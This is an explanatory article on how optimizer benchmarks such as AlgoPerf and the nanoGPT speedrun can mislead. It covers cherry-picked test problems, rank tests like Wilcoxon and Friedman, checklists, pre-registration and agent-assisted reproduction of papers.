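*Training neural networks faster with minimal tuning using pre-computed lists of hyperparameters* (2025) uses AlgoPerf's workloads to build short lists of NAdamW settings that work well across many problems. Such lists are useful, but a list's good score on those same workloads would be weak evidence that it performs well elsewhere.

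Adapting to nine varied workloads is harder than adapting to one, though. The AdEMAMix entry that came 12th in 2026 had an unusual advantage, because the organizers chose its settings from a trial of 100 configurations on all nine workloads, taking the one with the best average. It still reached only three targets. Some methods evidently have no single setting that works everywhere, at least among 100 candidates, and a suite that requires one setting will show this even if entrants know every problem in advance.

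### A score depends on the rivals

In AlgoPerf, as in performance profiles generally, adding or removing a competitor can change the order of the others. Gould and Scott (2016), in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, found this when comparing three programs on 207 least-squares problems, which involve finding the best fit to a set of linear equations. With all three programs included, mi35 looked the worst for anyone who wanted to stay within five times the fastest time. When they removed the leading program, mi35 beat the other remaining program over that whole range.

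They also constructed a small example with five problems and three solvers. These are the solving times:

| Solver | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 | AlgoPerf score, all three | AlgoPerf score, without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.93 | – |
| B | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

The last two columns show the scores that AlgoPerf's formula gives for their numbers. C scores slightly higher than B when A is included, but much lower when A is removed. B is much faster than C on the last two problems, but A is so fast there that B gets little credit for it when A is included.

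This effect may have decided the first AlgoPerf competition. CASPR Adaptive finished eighth, but it was so fast on the altered molecule workload that Schedule-Free AdamW exceeded the limit of four times the fastest time. Without CASPR Adaptive, the same rules and times would give Schedule-Free AdamW a score of about 0.81 instead of 0.71, and Distributed Shampoo about 0.80 instead of 0.78. Those scores are too close to determine the winner from rounded times.

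Gould and Scott propose removing the best solver, redrawing the profiles, and repeating until two solvers remain, which orders the runners-up more reliably. An author still shouldn't present a gap between two optimizers' AlgoPerf scores as a property of those two alone. The raw times are better evidence for comparing any pair.

### Cost and smaller suites

Scoring the first competition took about 49,240 hours on machines with eight graphics processors, or more than five and a half years on a single such machine. An external-tuning entry needed about 3,469 hours on average and a self-tuning entry about 1,847. Few research groups could run that much computation for every new idea. The organizers paid for the competition's computing time, but authors who want a complete result between rounds have to find their own.

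The 2026 round took much less computing time. With three repetitions and shorter time budgets, a self-tuning entry could use at most about 330 hours of training time, on machines with four newer processors. Running fewer problems would also reduce computing time, but the question is whether a small set can give the same ranking as the full one.

Gusev and Zaytsev tried this using only descriptions of the datasets. One of their best methods, farthest-first selection, starts with the dataset least like the average. It then repeatedly adds the dataset farthest from its nearest neighbor among those already chosen, so the set covers the whole range. Assuming that a method performs similarly on similar datasets, they prove an upper limit on the resulting error that falls as the set grows. The limit falls very slowly if the description has many features, so the experiments are better evidence than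 the theorem.

For farthest-first selection to do much better than random selection, the description has to capture what matters for the ranking. In an artificial test with an ideal description, farthest-first sets had an average correlation of 0.97 with the full ranking, against 0.90 for random sets. With a deliberately useless description, farthest-first sets averaged 0.89 and random sets 0.88.

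A set of datasets that better preserves the overall ranking of methods can be worse at identifying the best one. On the language tasks, farthest-first selection with cosine distance correlated better with the full ranking than random sets did, but its mean reciprocal rank was 0.44, compared with about 0.64 for random sets. Grouping the datasets into clusters and taking one from each gave a mean reciprocal rank of 0.69.

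*cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer, chooses its tasks differently. It starts from full results on a larger benchmark and gives each task $i$ a list $z_i$ of the scores that the tested models achieved on it. The distance between two tasks, $d_{ij}$, is the Euclidean distance between their lists. To choose a small set $S$ of tasks, it minimizes

$$E(S)=\frac{2a-b-c}{\bar d}$$

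$a$ is the average distance between a chosen task and any task in the full benchmark, $b$ is the average distance between two chosen tasks, and $c$ is the average distance between any two tasks. All three averages include each task's zero distance to itself, but $\bar d$, the average distance between different tasks, does not. $E(S)$ is low when the chosen tasks lie close to all the others (a small $a$) and differ from each other (a large $b$), while $c$ is the same for every set. A program starts from 100 different sets and keeps swapping one task for another as long as this lowers $E(S)$.

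This selection uses results, which is normally a warning sign of cherry-picking, but it aims to reproduce every model's score pattern rather than favor one model. Someone must first run the full benchmark, and the chosen tasks suit the models available at the time, so a new model with different strengths might score quite differently on the small set than on the full one.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

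The modded-nanoGPT speedrun, started by Keller Jordan, is the opposite of a broad suite. Contributors compete to train one small language model (124 million parameters) to a fixed validation loss as quickly as possible on one type of machine. By the time varunneal described it in a blog post, the record had fallen from 45 minutes to about 2.2. Jordan trusts such contests more than papers, saying "I only trust speedruns." Muon came out of this competition, and the developers of the large language models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted it.

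Each new speedrun record has to beat the previous one, which other people have already tuned hard, so nobody can win against a weak baseline. The code is public and a run takes minutes, so others can check the result. Muon's later success shows that an idea from the speedrun can work at a much larger scale.

However, the main contest can't show how much of a gain comes from the optimizer, because contributors may also change the model, data handling and low-level code. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes with rough estimates of the time each saved, about 28 seconds in all. The largest savings, about four seconds each, came from adjusting how far back the model looks in the text and from varying the batch size. Changes to the optimizer or its code saved only a few seconds.

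A newer track of the speedrun removes this problem. It fixes the model, data and architecture, and contributors can change only the optimizer and related settings, such as the learning-rate schedule and the starting parameters. The method that reaches the target in the fewest steps wins, and results must pass a statistical threshold to guard against lucky seeds. However, the track doesn't penalize methods whose steps take longer.

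The new track still has just one task, and contributors can try as many ideas on it as they like. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI coding agents made about 10,000 runs over two weeks, using about 14,000 processor-hours. They cut the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930, mostly by tuning settings and combining other people's published methods. When Prime Intellect required new ideas instead, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

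The statistical threshold guards against lucky seeds, but it can't detect a method that is tuned too closely to this task. The winning recipe included separate adjustments for several parts of the network and a schedule planned for 3,050 steps, although the model reached the target about 130 steps earlier. The contest doesn't test whether that recipe would help on another network, and the record leaves out failed ideas. A speedrun record is therefore good evidence that a method can train a small language model quickly, but weak evidence that it is a better optimizer in general.

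### Who uses AlgoPerf?

Nobody seems to have counted how many papers on new optimizers report AlgoPerf results, so it is unclear how much the suite has changed ordinary practice. Researchers do use parts of it. *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025) used the AlgoPerf competition's results to decide which optimizers to test on its own task. It included Schedule-Free AdamW because that method had won the self-tuning ranking, and replaced Shampoo with SOAP, a later relative that reportedly works better. The organizers' own *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (2025) uses AlgoPerf's targets and scoring to compare optimizers that need no learning rate. It also uses the score to choose each method's final settings, so it tunes and tests on the same workloads.

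*Purifying Shampoo* (2025), a study of how Shampoo works, reports results on three of the eight workloads: ViT, MRI reconstruction and molecules. It gives three reasons for the choice. The three include a larger version of a network already used in its small experiments. The winning Shampoo entry used the same settings on all three, which removes one confounder. Those settings also made the optimizer's running averages change fastest, which matters for the part of Shampoo under study. None of these reasons depends on which method does best, and the paper investigates an existing optimizer instead of promoting a new one. But it ran each method up to five times on two workloads and only once on ViT, so even a careful partial use of AlgoPerf loses some of the protection of the full rules.

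## How should an author choose problems, and how can a reader check the choice?

If an author can't run a full benchmark suite, or no suite covers their kind of problem, they should choose test problems by a written rule before running the new method on any of them, then report all the results. Readers can check much of this from the paper, but they usually can't see when the author chose the problems, which is the main argument for checklists, registration and neutral comparisons.

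### Choosing the problems

Suppose an author has invented an optimizer that should help when batches are small and gradients are noisy, and has enough computing time to test it on six workloads.

An author should settle the claim first, because it determines which problems are relevant. In *Best Practices for Comparing Optimization Algorithms*, Beiranvand, Hare and Lucet (2017) advise identifying exactly where a new method differs from its predecessors. One of their examples is a method that changed how a family of algorithms handles nonconvex functions, which can curve downwards as well as upwards. Its inventors compared it with other members of the family on nonconvex problems. Comparing it with a different kind of algorithm on smooth, bowl-shaped functions would have taught readers very little. By the same reasoning, someone proposing the small-batch optimizer should test it on workloads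 that people really train with small batches, and should include rivals designed to reduce noise.

Next, the author lists the candidates. Suppose 14 workloads fit the description. The author used two of them while developing the method, so they are no longer a fair test, and the paper should report their results separately. Four others are excluded because they take more than two days to train. The author draws six of the remaining eight at random and publishes the list, the selection rule and the random seed before starting the runs.

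Drawing problems at random matters because an author can often guess the results in advance. Someone who knows that Adam-style methods do well on transformers could pick six favorable workloads without running anything. Choosing problems by a rule based on the data alone, like the ones Gusev and Zaytsev tested, would also prevent this.

Beiranvand and colleagues recommend including both easy and hard problems, and they warn about accidental patterns. In one widely used set of test functions, about half the solutions lie at whole-number coordinates, which helps any algorithm that rounds. Moving each problem by a random amount and rerunning the algorithm exposes such shortcuts, just as it exposed the metaheuristics that drift towards zero. Starting points can matter just as much. On one test function, a simple search finds the exact minimum in 4 iterations from (0.5, 0.5) but needs 63 just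 to get close from (0.51, 0.51). Authors should therefore run every method from the same set of several starting points.

LaTorre and colleagues accept home-made problems when nobody has tackled that kind of problem before or when a real application has special requirements. They require an author who uses such problems to describe in detail how the problems were made and to share all of them.

The author should also give a reason for every exclusion. Dau and colleagues ask anyone who uses only part of their archive to explain why, and they give two examples of acceptable reasons: the method is too slow for the large datasets, or it only works on heartbeat recordings. They praised a paper that gave the first reason. A good reason is a rule that a reader can apply to the whole list, which "unsuitable for our method" is not. For example, if the author left out four workloads because they take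 more than two days, no workload in the paper should take three.

An author should report every problem tried, including the failures. Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking in Optimization*, recommend keeping a journal of all experiments, even those that never reach a paper. They also recommend a section on preliminary runs that mentions changes that didn't work and problems that turned out to be too hard, "if they provide new insight". That condition weakens the advice, since few authors find their failures insightful. Giving each problem tried a single line would be safer and take little space.

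Dau and colleagues argue that when a method has mixed results, saying that it works well in some domains is useful only if one can tell in advance which ones. They recommend a "Texas sharpshooter plot", named after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. For each dataset, it compares the gain predicted from the training data with the gain on the test data. If the two agree, users can tell when to choose the new method. Someone proposing an optimizer could do something similar by using short runs to predict which workloads it will perform best on.

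Finally, a paper's claims should be no broader than the problems it tests. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues repeat the advice to limit claims to the problems tested, to be cautious about other problems of the same kind, and very cautious about other kinds. Beiranvand and colleagues recommend at least 20 problems, and say that an experiment with only a few should be called a "case study" or "proof of concept". Even AlgoPerf, which has fewer than ten workloads, would fall short of that standard. The threshold is probably too strict for neural networks, where a single problem can take hours or days to run, but either label would suit many papers on optimizers.

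If the small-batch optimizer wins on four of the six workloads, the author can write that it "reached the target sooner than tuned AdamW on four of six small-batch workloads, drawn at random from eight that train within two days". This result would not support a title about faster deep learning in general.

### What a reader can check

A reader can start by comparing the paper's problems with those in earlier papers on similar methods. LaTorre and colleagues point out that when authors assemble their own set, it is very hard to know whether the selection favors their method. Authors who do this usually also have to run all the rival methods themselves, because nobody has published results on the same problems. But authors can have good reasons to avoid the usual problems, since a field's standard tasks may suit its older methods. Unusual problems, or a partial selection such as 11 datasets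 from a collection of 85, are a warning sign mainly when the authors don't explain the choice.

A reader can also look for a later neutral comparison, where new methods tend to lose much of their lead. If a recent method has not yet been through one, its lead is provisional.

If the paper prints a result for each problem, the reader can also remove one problem at a time and see whether the winner changes. In this invented example, two optimizers train five networks, and the numbers give each one's training time as a percentage of AdamW's:

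| Workload | New optimizer | Rival | New optimizer's average without this workload | Rival's average without this workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 96 | 90 | **82.5** | 91.5 |
| Speech | 98 | 93 | **82.0** | 90.8 |
| Translation | 95 | 91 | **82.8** | 91.3 |
| Ad clicks | 97 | 94 | **82.3** | 90.5 |
| Molecules | 40 | 88 | 96.5 | **92.0** |
| Average of all five | **85.2** | 91.2 | | |

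The new optimizer has the better average across the five workloads, but the rival is faster on every workload except molecules. If the reader removes molecules, the rival has the better average. Removing any other workload leaves the new optimizer ahead. The author can truthfully claim that the new optimizer is much faster on molecules, but calling it "the fastest optimizer across five workloads" would mislead a reader who trains anything else.

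Removing one problem at a time shows whether a result depends on a single problem, but it can't detect cherry-picking. In the imaginary paper, First Quarter Truncation beat Euclidean distance on all 20 datasets, so it would still win on every remaining dataset if any ten were removed. When a paper doesn't explain how it chose its datasets, a perfect record should make a reader more suspicious.

### Statistical tests across several problems

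A test across several problems estimates how easily luck could have produced the results. For two methods, Dau and colleagues recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes into account the size of each win as well as the number of wins:

1. Calculate the difference between the two methods on each problem.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs, so that the smallest gets rank 1.
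3. Add up the ranks of the problems that each method won.
4. Calculate how often the smaller sum would be at least this small if a coin flip had decided each winner.

In the invented table, the differences are 6, 5, 4 and 3 in the rival's favor and 48 in the new optimizer's favor. The rival's ranks add up to 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10, and the new optimizer's single win has rank 5. If each problem were equally likely to favor either optimizer, there would be 32 equally likely patterns of wins, and 10 of them would give the new optimizer a rank sum of 5 or less. The two-sided probability, which counts lopsided results in either direction, is 20/32, or about 0.63. The test gives no evidence that either optimizer is better. Because the win on molecules counts only as a rank of 5, it can't dominate the result as it does in the average.

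With few problems, the test can't produce strong evidence at all. The most lopsided result is that one method wins everything, which happens in 2 of the $2^n$ ways that $n$ coins can fall:

$$p_{\min}=\frac{2}{2^n}$$

| Problems | Smallest possible two-sided $p$ | Smallest $p$ with one loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.0625 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

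With six problems, a method must win on all of them to reach the usual 5% significance threshold, and with five it cannot reach it. The author who won on four of six workloads could not have reached a p-value below about 0.16. A one-sided test would halve these p-values, but an author should decide to use one before seeing the results.

For three or more methods, Dau and colleagues start with the Friedman test. It ranks the $k$ methods on each of the $n$ problems and calculates each method's average rank, $R_j$. If all the methods were equally good, every average would be close to $(k+1)/2$. The test measures how far the averages stray from this value:

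$$\chi^2_F=\frac{12n}{k(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(R_j-\frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2$$

A large value means that at least two of the methods probably differ, but not which ones. To find out which, Dau and colleagues run a Wilcoxon test on every pair. Five methods make ten pairs, and with ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%, so they apply Holm's correction. The smallest of the ten $p$-values has to be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9 and so on, until one fails. LaTorre and colleagues say that authors who skip such a correction can't claim that their method beat all the others.

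The correction raises the number of problems an author needs. With ten pairs of methods, the smallest $p$-value must be below 0.005, which is impossible with eight problems. If the author tests only the new method against each of four rivals, the threshold is 0.0125, and eight problems can be enough.

A critical difference diagram places each method on a number line at its average rank, and a thick bar joins methods that don't differ significantly. Dau and colleagues reproduce one from a paper that introduced MPdist, a way of measuring the distance between time series. Among five methods, an older classifier called Rotation Forest has the best average rank, at 2.28, but a bar joins it to MPdist and one other method. MPdist is significantly better than Euclidean distance. The diagram therefore supports the claim that MPdist is among the leading methods, but not that it is the best. The bar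 doesn't show that the methods are equally good, because tests on more problems might find a significant difference.

The name comes from an older procedure that the statistician Janez Demšar recommended. It treats two methods as different if their average ranks are at least this far apart:

$$CD=q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6n}}$$

For five methods at the 5% level, $q$ is 2.728. With eight problems, the critical difference is about 2.2, more than half the distance between the best possible average rank (1) and the worst (5). With 30 problems, it falls to 1.1.

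No test can correct for a selection that an author made after seeing the results. Each of these calculations assumes that either method could have won by luck on every problem in the table, but losses could not appear there if the author kept only the wins. The Wilcoxon test would give First Quarter Truncation a $p$-value of about 0.000002 on its 20 datasets, although it is worse than its baseline on most of the archive. To account for the selection, a reader would need to know which problems the author tried and left out, and it would then be simpler to test the full set.

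### Checklists

Dehghani and colleagues propose a checklist of nine questions for reviewers and the area chairs who supervise them. One is whether a reviewer who demands a certain benchmark has a reason beyond its being a "must-have". Others are whether reviewers explained why poor results on some tasks count against a paper, and whether the authors had the resources for the extra experiments requested. They would protect authors from unreasonable demands and might make it less damaging to report a loss. None covers how or when the authors chose their problems, so the checklist does more to counter the benchmark lottery than to stop authors from rigging it. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues' checklist addresses rigging more directly, with questions about whether the authors justify their selection of problems and what they did to avoid "cherry-picking results".

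Conference checklists only partly help a reader check how authors chose their problems. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rejects submissions without review if they leave out its 2026 checklist. None of the checklist's 16 questions asks how authors chose their datasets. The first two tell authors to match their claims to how far the results can generalize and to consider their scope if they tested on only a few datasets. Another asks for error bars or significance tests. The question about computing resources asks whether the whole project needed more computation than the reported experiments, for example because some failed. An honest answer would tell a reader whether there were unreported runs, but not which problems they used. Answering "no" to a question is generally not a reason for rejection. IJCAI (2026), a conference on artificial intelligence, also offers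 a reproducibility checklist but doesn't expect authors to submit it.

NeurIPS also has a category for negative results, but its reviewing guidelines require such papers to be surprising and to change how researchers approach an important question (NeurIPS, 2026). A paper reporting that a new optimizer failed to beat AdamW on ten workloads would probably be rejected, so authors still have little reason to write it. Under the same guidelines, insights from evaluating existing methods can count as original, which should help neutral comparisons.

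### Registering experiments in advance

Registration means writing down the hypotheses, problems and analysis in a dated document before running the experiments, as is common in clinical trials and psychology. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) traces registration in machine learning to a 2020 NeurIPS workshop, where reviewers judged plans before any results existed, and to a short template that Hofman and colleagues proposed in 2023. For an optimizer, the document would list the workloads, baselines, tuning ranges, targets and scoring rule.

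Some researchers now register their experimental plans voluntarily. For *The norm, not the labels* (2026), on neural networks that predict stress in materials, the researchers put their plans in a public repository before the four runs that decided the paper's claims. Their code would not start any run whose settings differed from the registered ones. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) lists which training runs the researchers made before they froze the plan and which they added afterwards, so readers can treat the two differently.

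In *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), the researchers froze their plan in a private repository and published its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the document. Readers can use the hash to check that a copy of the plan is genuine, but only the researchers can see when they froze it, as the paper acknowledges. Posting the hash publicly before the first run would have let readers verify the timing. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* reports that its researchers wrote a program to enforce their registration rules and later found no evidence that it had ever run.

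Even a plan with a reliable date leaves two loopholes. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues note that a computational experiment, unlike a clinical trial, is easy to run and rerun before registering it. An author could try an optimizer on 20 workloads in private and then register the five it won. Researchers can also register a study and never publish it if it fails, which is called the file-drawer problem. Registered reports deal with the second loophole and weaken the first. Reviewers accept or reject the plan before the results exist, so the author can publish even if the optimizer loses and has less to gain from trying the experiments in secret.

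The four papers from 2026 show that registration is practical in machine learning. None of them introduces an optimizer, and they are too few to show that habits are changing.

### Neutral comparisons

A neutral comparison is the only one of these remedies that doesn't depend on the author's honesty, because other people choose the problems and run the methods. But it comes later, takes a lot of computing time and earns researchers less credit than proposing a new method.

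AI coding agents could make reproductions much cheaper. In Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), a community project, participants used agents to try to reproduce the main claims of papers from ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 people examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. Automated judges found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. They rated 266 papers (12%) as fully reproduced. Missing code, missing data and small-scale tests limited the exercise, and independent teams reached conflicting results for 242 papers.

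The agents did far more checking than volunteers could have done by hand, but their task was to reproduce what each paper reported, not to make a neutral comparison. First Quarter Truncation would have passed, because every number in its table is correct. To detect the problem, an agent would also have to run the method on the other 65 datasets.
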